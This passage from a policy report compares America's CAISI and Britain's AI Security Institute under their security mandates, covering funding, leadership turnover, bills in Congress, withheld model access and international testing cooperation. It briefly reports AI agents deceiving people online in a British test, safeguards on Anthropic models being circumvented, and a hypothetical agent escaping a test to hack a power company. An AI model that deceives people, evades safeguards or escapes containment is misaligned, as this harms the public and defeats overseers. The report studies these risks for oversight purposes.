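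| Evaluation ecosystem | "AI reliability and performance" | The US AISI's work on testing and standards; the AI Safety Institute Consortium | Partly carried out |
| Tests of frontier models | "National security risks" | Biden's instructions to the US AISI in October 2024 | Carried out and continuing |
| Secure-by-design systems | "Resilient and secure AI development" | Security as a quality of trustworthy AI in NIST's 2023 framework | Related work on agents and data centres begun; intelligence standard unconfirmed |
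| Incident response | Preparation "if systems fail" | Advice on managing risk in NIST's 2023 framework | Voluntary practices issued in October; revised playbooks unconfirmed |
| DNA screening | Screening for "malicious actors" | The 2024 screening framework | Old framework in force; no public replacement by August |
| Changes to NIST's framework | "Eliminate references" to three subjects | The 2023 framework itself | Revision in progress |

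### Reactions in July 2025 and a year later

Several organisations that wanted more oversight of AI welcomed parts of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, placed the call for research on interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of it. ARI thought many of the provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. It was more worried about withholding federal money from states with strict AI laws, which could alienate Republicans who value states' independence, and about buying only "objective" models, which could alienate Democrats concerned about bias.

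The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also praised the research agenda and recognised proposals in it similar to its own. FAS had wanted the government to go further by favouring interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, published a more critical article on its website. AEI's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability first among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooked, even though the plan has a section on the subject. Its larger point was that such risks may need more active federal involvement, and a research programme does leave companies free to release models that nobody understands.

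Business leaders praised the plan for reasons other than its safety measures. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised the plan's mission to win the AI race and its focus on the benefits of AI.

A year later, Whitford and Dress (2026), two journalists at the regulatory news service MLex, thought the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient because AI had become much better at hacking and at acting on its own. But in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, they added that the White House's response to security weaknesses had departed from the plan and made markets uncertain. In June 2026, for example, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.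 The plan's detailed proposals on export controls had concerned chips and chip-making equipment.

The Wilson Center was fairly positive about the plan as a whole. By its count, the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The center could not verify the other 33 from public information, which does not mean agencies had abandoned them. It found the most progress on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by publishing a document, and less on those that required construction, money or agreement with others.

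### Safety by another name, or only security

The safety provisions follow the same pattern. A list of practices for handling incidents is complete once it is written, whereas interpretability needs years of funded research and DNA screening needs enforced rules. Tests of frontier models are an exception, because CAISI has done many of them even though they require skilled staff. But their stated subject is mostly misuse, which any security agency would want to prevent.

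Supporters can fairly say that the plan kept several safety measures under an administration that disliked the word "safety". It is harder to show that the security wording was the reason, as they also claim. If both parties already agreed on many of these measures, as Americans for Responsible Innovation believed, they might have survived in plainer language too. The measures also did not need to pass a vote, because the White House could issue the plan without one.

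The critics are right that the race came first, but some of the safety measures had substance. DARPA's account of misaligned agents is as frank as anything the British institute has published. The purpose of the research is a greater concern. On the programme's web page, *AI Forge*, DARPA says it expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Its guide describes military systems that act too fast for traditional human oversight. An army that understood its agents better might use that knowledge to catch their mistakes, or to justify letting them act alone in more dangerous situations.

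Civilians could still benefit, but only if DARPA funds the projects and lets the universities publish what they learn. For example, a method that explains why a military agent ignored an order could also help a bank find out why its own agent moved a customer's money.

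## Whether the institutes gained or lost authority

Supporters of the security framing expected it to help the institutes. They thought a body that guards against hackers and hostile states would be hard to dismiss as a censor or a brake on business. They expected politicians to leave it alone and fund it, companies to show it their unreleased models, and ministers to listen to its findings. When Howard Lutnick announced CAISI in June 2025, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised its focus on security but added in the group's press release that lawmakers still had to give it "sufficient resources and authority".

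Authority can mean legal power, such as the power to stop a company from releasing a model, or influence, when companies and officials act on advice they are free to ignore. Neither institute has ever had legal power over releases, so the question is mainly whether the new mandates brought them influence and the money to use it.

### Money, staff and access to models

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the total at about $15 million because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split across two years. A wiki article, *US AI Safety Institute*, which is a weak source, gives the old institute's initial budget in March 2024 as also $10 million. If that figure is right, CAISI's regular funding did not grow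 with its new mandate.

The British institute has much more funding than CAISI, though estimates of the gap vary. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts it at about eight times, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* at about ten. Some of the disagreement comes from the loan. The first two estimates imply similar British budgets, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million.

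CAISI gained access to more companies. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the US AISI had announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including tests in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

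NIST did not break down by year the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed, so some may date from before the name change. A quick automated test may also count the same as weeks of expert work in that total.

| | UK institute before February 2025 | UK institute since | US AISI | CAISI since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Initial £100 million for its predecessor, announced by the UK government in April 2023 | Almost six times CAISI's in mid-2026, Transformer; about eight times in November 2026, ABC News | $10 million in March 2024, *US AI Safety Institute* | Up to $10 million for 2026, Roll Call; about $15 million with the loan, Transformer |
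| Staff | Two dozen researchers in February 2024, by the institute's own count | More than three times CAISI's in mid-2026, Transformer | No reliable figure | Less than a third of the UK institute's in mid-2026, Transformer |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary, with priority access pledged to its predecessor, as the science department noted in 2023 | Still voluntary in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri | Two companies in August 2024, MeriTalk | Five companies in May 2026, NIST |
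| Evaluations | 16 models by November 2024, by the institute's own count | No comparable total | No reliable figure | More than 40 by May 2026, NIST |
| Power over companies | None, according to the department's 2023 founding paper | None in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri | None; agreements voluntary in 2024 | None in mid-2026, Transformer |
| Place in government | The science department, 2023 | The same, with close links to the cyber security centre and the prime minister in 2026, Transformer | NIST, 2023 | NIST, with staff asked to report informally to the White House by November 2026, ABC News |

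### CAISI's public record in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in about four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had not disclosed why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

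In June, between those two departures, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* reported that the department cited national security. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

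The American government could keep a model from customers, but CAISI did not hold that power. Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary access to new models, states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic came from export law and was unrelated to CAISI's tests.

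In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, although finding such flaws is part of CAISI's work.

CAISI also became less visible. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. NIST had already announced the agreements in a press release. More seriously, CAISI's published assessments stopped in June, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

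The halt seems to have been incomplete. The Wilson Center's August audit listed a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, released only in July, and NIST published the centre's advice on incidents with AI agents in October. Officials may have allowed exceptions for foreign models and general guidance.

Publishing results matters a great deal for a body that cannot give orders. The Associated Press story compares CAISI with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A carmaker has a reason to fix a weak door frame if buyers can read about it, but an AI company that receives a private report has less reason to act, especially if a fix would delay a release.

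### Accounts from unnamed sources

The reasons for these events are less certain. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that officials demanded Burns's resignation after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. This fits the timing, because the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

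Transformer describes the decision on Mythos and Fable as a "war of influence" among people close to Trump, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and technology investor David Sacks. In this account, officials briefed Fall on what the models could do, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but the results had little effect on the decision. Transformer found that CAISI also played a minor role in the decisions on GPT-5.6.

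Fall had more to do with ending the restrictions. According to Financial Express, Politico reported that he was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Transformer credits pressure from Bessent and Wiles with reopening the models. Both accounts could be true if Fall handled the technical questions while others decided how to act on the answers.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. Critics feared the White House might soften findings that embarrassed technology companies. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because a centre with more access to the president would also have more to lose by annoying him.

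Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI, and stressing the centre's weakness would help that case. Even so, the article concludes that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

### Bills in Congress

CAISI exists because a Commerce secretary wants it to, and another could close it. Several bills would give it a basis in law.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. It would write CAISI into law and have NIST build tools for attacking and defending AI systems in tests. According to MeriTalk, it would also require safeguards against AI-assisted chemical, biological and cyber threats. The standards would remain voluntary. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but never became law.

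On 25 June, the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials but putting "security" in the American name for the first time. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers.

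The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule limits what such bills can authorise, and the limit stood at $20 million.

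Obernolte also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would put existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. According to Transformer, the draft, called the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors, and every frontier developer would have to employ one, though developers could ignore their auditors' advice. Licensing would give CAISI real power, though more over auditors than over AI companies.

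Most Democrats disliked the draft's limits on state laws, and by the summer Transformer thought the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress. But in late November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to pass a bill from the summer before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. That bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and it appears to be the same proposal or one closely based on it.

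The bills that create the strongest powers give them to someone other than CAISI. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill also requires independent audits and incident reports. CAISI would be an obvious source of technical advice, but the secretary would decide.

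The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make pre-release reviews compulsory. Developers would give their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline. The bill is now before two House committees.

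Only Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would clearly strengthen NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by having it lead the testing and verification of models.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January must be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker than the federal rules. The new Congress may be keener to regulate, but Trump can still veto its bills.

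### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, technology executives signed an accord at the White House. TechRadar reported that their companies promised to evaluate their own models, hire outside auditors and give their boards oversight of the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). The accord was voluntary, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

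CAISI could be useful here because auditors need good tests, and it has spent years developing them. But companies can keep all three promises without consulting it, and it has no task in the published accounts of the accord.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders Trump named came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, not the Commerce Department. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that the group would answer to Trump and Wiles.

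The force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. It will review how companies report breaches and suggest better responses under existing government powers. TechRadar reported that the force would also work on biosecurity and standards, both of which CAISI already handles, and that officials could later extend the group or transfer its work elsewhere.

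CAISI and the force also overlap in their dealings with companies. CAISI's web page still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role NIST kept in the latest name change. But according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, which gives a company with a complaint about a test reason to call Clayton's office first.

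The force might still strengthen CAISI, because Clayton needs technical advice and CAISI has some of the best AI scientists in the federal government. Transformer had reported in the summer that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for testing new models. But Clayton's priority was the race with other countries. He said when he took the job that "the risk of not being first is high."

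### Influence without legal power in Britain

The UK institute has no more legal power than CAISI, but more people in government seem to use its work. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director.

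The institute's findings also reach developers. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several weaknesses and mention none found by CAISI. CAISI may also have found weaknesses and reported them in classified settings. But the credit given to the institute is good evidence that two American companies took a foreign government's tests seriously enough to acknowledge the results.

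The institute's greatest public influence under its security name came when Andy Burnham read part of its directors' letter to MPs in November 2026. The letter was a safety warning about human control of AI. Trump has done nothing similar for CAISI.

Its position is still fragile because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it depends on the goodwill of AI companies and would need legislation to compel them to share a model. Despite its closeness to the prime minister, it quickly lost access to new models in September when the White House asked for them to be withheld, and regained it after 17 days.

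Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for British firms that test AI for power networks and other critical services, and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This would give it influence at home whatever the US government did. The work would go beyond the institute's current remit in security research, and they say that expanding the remit would need a political decision.

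### How far the security framing explains the difference

The British and American governments gave their institutes mandates centred on security within four months of each other. The British institute became a source of advice to the prime minister, while the American one lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. The focus on security cannot by itself explain why they fared so differently.

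The shift to security may have helped CAISI survive. The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order on its first day but kept the institute, gave it new tasks and signed agreements with three more companies. Later, a politically divided committee of Congress voted unanimously to make it permanent under a name that included "security". Americans for Responsible Innovation had found bipartisan support for much of the institute's work, so it might also have survived without "security" in its name.

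The shift to security did not bring the American institute more money, and it is doubtful that it brought the British one more. CAISI's appropriation stayed at about the old level. Britain had committed £100 million to its institute's predecessor in 2023, when ministers were talking about safety. The gap between the two budgets therefore predates both new names, and it explains much of the difference in what the institutes can do. With three times the staff, the British institute can test more models and still have people free to advise ministers.

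The evidence on access to companies' models is mixed, because companies cooperated with both governments before and after the focus changed from safety to security. Three companies signed agreements with CAISI under its new mandate, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed with its predecessor, the US AISI, and the British institute tested 16 models before it was renamed.

Hostility to Anthropic probably explains Burns's removal and may have contributed to the restrictions on Mythos and Fable, though the company's partners had also reported ways around its safeguards. It does not explain the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, CAISI's absence from Gold Eagle, or why Congress gave the centre so little money.

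Personal connections also mattered. Leung could take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister, whereas Fall had to compete with a Treasury secretary and a chief of staff who knew the president far better. A longer-serving director might have built more influence, but CAISI has not had one since Fall left.

The security framing may have weakened CAISI by drawing more powerful officials into AI policy. A small office inside NIST was a natural place to deal with frontier models while the main concerns were measurement and standards. Once the models became a national security matter, the intelligence director, export control officials and the president's closest advisers took an interest in the decisions. The British institute was less exposed because it worked closely with the cyber security centre and had recruited from GCHQ, so it was already among the bodies ministers consult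 about security.

This explanation fits the events but is hard to prove, because Trump's advisers might have taken over the decisions whether the work was called safety or security. The same reasoning could lead to measures like Gottheimer's bill, which would give the NSA a standing power to hold back a dangerous model. The American government currently has no such power.

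## Effects on scientific cooperation between countries

Critics of the security framing expect it to damage scientific cooperation by leading governments to keep test results secret and suspect foreign scientists who ask for them. Supporters expect allies to share more, because countries that fear the same hackers already exchange intelligence about them. Both predictions could be true if allies share more with each other and less with other countries.

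### What the institutes share

AI institutes cooperate by testing the same model together, agreeing on methods, exchanging staff and getting access to unreleased models. Sharing a method is easy and reveals little. Access to an unreleased model is more sensitive, because a thief could misuse the model and it belongs to a company. The British institute needs consent from OpenAI or Anthropic, and in 2026 it learned that it might also need the US government's consent.

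*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Governments coordinate when they state shared views or goals and then act separately, as ministers did in their joint statement at the Seoul summit. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the British and American institutes did when they tested models. A government can coordinate with almost anyone at little risk, but collaboration requires some trust.

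### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), expresses hope for "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The members have published three joint tests.

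| Published | What the members tested | Main finding | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model, on school mathematics, reading and questions in 14 languages | Small differences in method change the scores | Led with Britain and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two open models, on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards are slightly weaker outside English | Not listed as a participant |
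| July 2025 | AI agents, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking | Agents were less safe than chatbots had been, and AI judges were unreliable | Not listed as a participant |

The first test showed why governments need shared methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model solved 89.9% of the mathematics problems in the Singaporean team's test and 96.4% in the American team's. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one, partly because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model. If two governments disagreed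 in this way about a model's knowledge of nerve agents, its developer could quote the more reassuring result.

The second test needed native speakers, whom no single institute could supply for every language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked an AI judge's verdicts by hand. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. Each result came from a single run, so the smaller differences between languages may not be meaningful.

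Members did not have equal influence over this work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the language test as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan researchers annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but they did not choose the models or define the measures. Singapore built the tools and ran the tests. Kenya had a larger role in the third test, to which it and France contributed new tasks and tools, according to the UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

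In the third test, agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, while the best results in the earlier chatbot test were around 99%. The UK AISI cautions that the two tests used different models and subjects. The AI judges disagreed with human annotators in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient. In the hacking tasks, agents ran into software faults in 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities.

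The members were studying fraud and hacking together while their network still had "safety" in its name. They relied mainly on public tests, and most of the models were open, so anyone could download them. Their success is good evidence that countries can share methods, but it does not show that they would share a dangerous discovery about an unreleased model.

The change to security also cannot explain the United States' absence from the second test. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) is dated 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle announced the British institute's new name and almost four months before Lutnick announced CAISI. Trump had taken office three weeks before the paper's date, which may have mattered, or the members may have divided up the work. The Australian Government says American representatives still attended the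 network's meeting in July 2025.

### The network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December. Britain became the network's coordinator. The government said the "re-focus" reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

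The members did not replace "safety" with "security". The word "measurement" is closer to the vocabulary of NIST, the American centre's parent agency, and may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. This is a guess, since the British government did not mention American wishes.

The technical work continued under the new name. After San Diego, the members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, explain their methods and report how uncertain the results are, according to the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They completed their first guide to good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide builds on a NIST document, so American methods still influenced the network even though the United States did not take part in two of its joint tests.

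Several members kept "safety" in their own names. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) refers to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and to a French institute for "AI Evaluation and Security". These bodies work on the same guidance as the British and American ones, so an institute's name seems to make little difference, at least for sharing methods.

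### The models withheld from British testers

Cooperation on access to unreleased models proved more difficult. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the White House wanted American systems secured before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

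Anthropic had already kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations had access. In its announcement of the model, quoted in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company said it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad as soon as possible.

The American official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". But Henry de Zoete, one of the British institute's directors, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that his staff tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American agencies had finished with Astra first, or the government had not applied the policy as consistently as the official claimed.

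The stated reason makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because officials will want to fix any unknown flaws it finds in American government software before more people can use it. But the British testers lose time. If a company plans to release a model in a month and the American review takes three weeks, the institute has time for little more than automated tests.

Britain and the United States were meanwhile sharing more on defence. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Burnham was due to announce a partnership between a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* quoted the partnership's aim of speeding up "trusted, interoperable capabilities that enhance deterrence". The two allies were therefore moving closer on military uses of AI because of a common threat, in the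 same week that concern for American security was keeping British scientists away from new models.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He said the government had spent weeks working with the American government and the companies "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement did not show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

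The interruption may also have lasted longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give. Those 17 days run from Politico's report to a newspaper report on 11 October that Britain had regained access, but the institute already lacked Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote his letter. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, described September's events as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

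The episode is the best evidence for the view that a focus on security harms cooperation, because the White House gave a security reason for making a close ally wait. But the two governments at least partly settled the matter within weeks, and the White House might have made the same request of an AI *Safety* Institute. Narayan did not treat the settlement as permanent, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

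### Britain, Canada and the Five Eyes

Britain and Canada's renewal of a partnership later in October supports the opposite view. They had announced it in May 2024 as a partnership on the "Science of AI Safety" and now called it a partnership on AI security. In the text printed by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promised to work on common security standards, hold regular exchanges on new AI capabilities and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

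They also planned to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their staff have security clearances and protected communications, so a British scientist could tell a Canadian colleague exactly how a model helped with a cyberattack, which the scientist could not put in a public report. Here the security framing lets scientists share findings they would otherwise keep to themselves.

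However, six of the network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Suppose the British institute learned that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software. Officials in Ottawa might hear within days, while officials in Seoul might have to wait for a public warning, even if Korean hospitals used the same software. Britain and Canada could avoid this delay by sending other countries a warning without the technical details. The partnership's text mentions sharing lessons on resilience, but only between the two countries.

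The partnership also does not solve the problem of access, because neither country can give the other an unreleased model that belongs to an American company.

### Cooperation with China

China has never belonged to the network. Its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together existing universities and research institutes. Most of China's cooperation with Western countries on AI safety has been between scientists rather than governments.

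Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Scientists from China and the West have signed consensus statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These statements can show officials in both countries that their own experts agree about a danger, but they do not commit any government to act.

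The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, under Trump, the two countries announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI.

An incident channel is useful because one side might mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect the American government. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened and how to stop the agent. Trump agreed to the channel even though he had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", which suggests that security concerns can get rivals to talk when appeals to shared rules do not. But Beijing might not believe the message, since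 a government that had launched an attack could send the same one.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues identify several ways joint safety research could harm a country. It might make AI more capable everywhere, as happened when training on human feedback made models both safer and more useful. It might help a rival catch up, or reveal secrets about weapons. A dishonest partner could also hide a backdoor in equipment the two sides built together.

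Some safety knowledge carries little of this risk. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans gained if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by mistake, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. The two countries later worked together to test ways of verifying arms control agreements.

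Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared protocols the most suitable subjects for international cooperation on AI. Verification means checking that another party has kept a promise, for example that a data centre is not training a forbidden kind of model. Both sides need to trust the method, which is a good reason to develop it together. The promise would also need precise wording, since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons are much less suitable, because good test questions can reveal what a weapon-maker needs to know.

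Even friendly institutes limit what they publish. The Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and successful jailbreaks. The table shows how these considerations apply to different kinds of findings.

| Finding | Main danger in sharing it | Who could reasonably receive it |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a test or report uncertainty | Very little | Anyone |
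| A warning that an agent has escaped | Exposes flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Affected countries, including rivals, with the technical details removed |
| A way to check what a data centre is doing | Reveals commercial secrets or hides a backdoor | Rivals, if both sides can inspect it |
| Questions that test knowledge of weapons | Helps someone make a weapon | Allies with cleared staff |
| An unreleased model | Theft or misuse | Trusted testers, with the developer's consent |

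A government that treats AI as a security matter has good reason to keep the last two kinds of finding secret, but applying the same secrecy to the others would do harm. The British institute avoided this mistake in August 2026 by publishing a detailed account of how agents in its own test had deceived people online. Developers in any country, including China, could use the account to learn what to watch for.

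### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders warned of risks to both "safety and security".

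The leaders wanted companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The leaders also urged UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and convene countries when AI systems passed certain capability levels. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the proposal. On the same day, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

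The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most because most developers of frontier models work there. The signatories could refuse to let a company sell an untested model in their own countries, but that would not stop an American company from using it internally. They also did not create an institution or say which capabilities would trigger a meeting.

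Britain's absence is surprising, since Burnham later proposed something similar. He may not have wanted to be associated with a text that Washington had not signed. According to Business Standard, he hoped Britain could be one of the "honest brokers" between other nations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think the British institute is well suited to that role, because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

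### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the four guardrails he described to MPs in November 2026. He wants the G20 to agree to it at the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He has also offered other countries the institute's expertise. The UK Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

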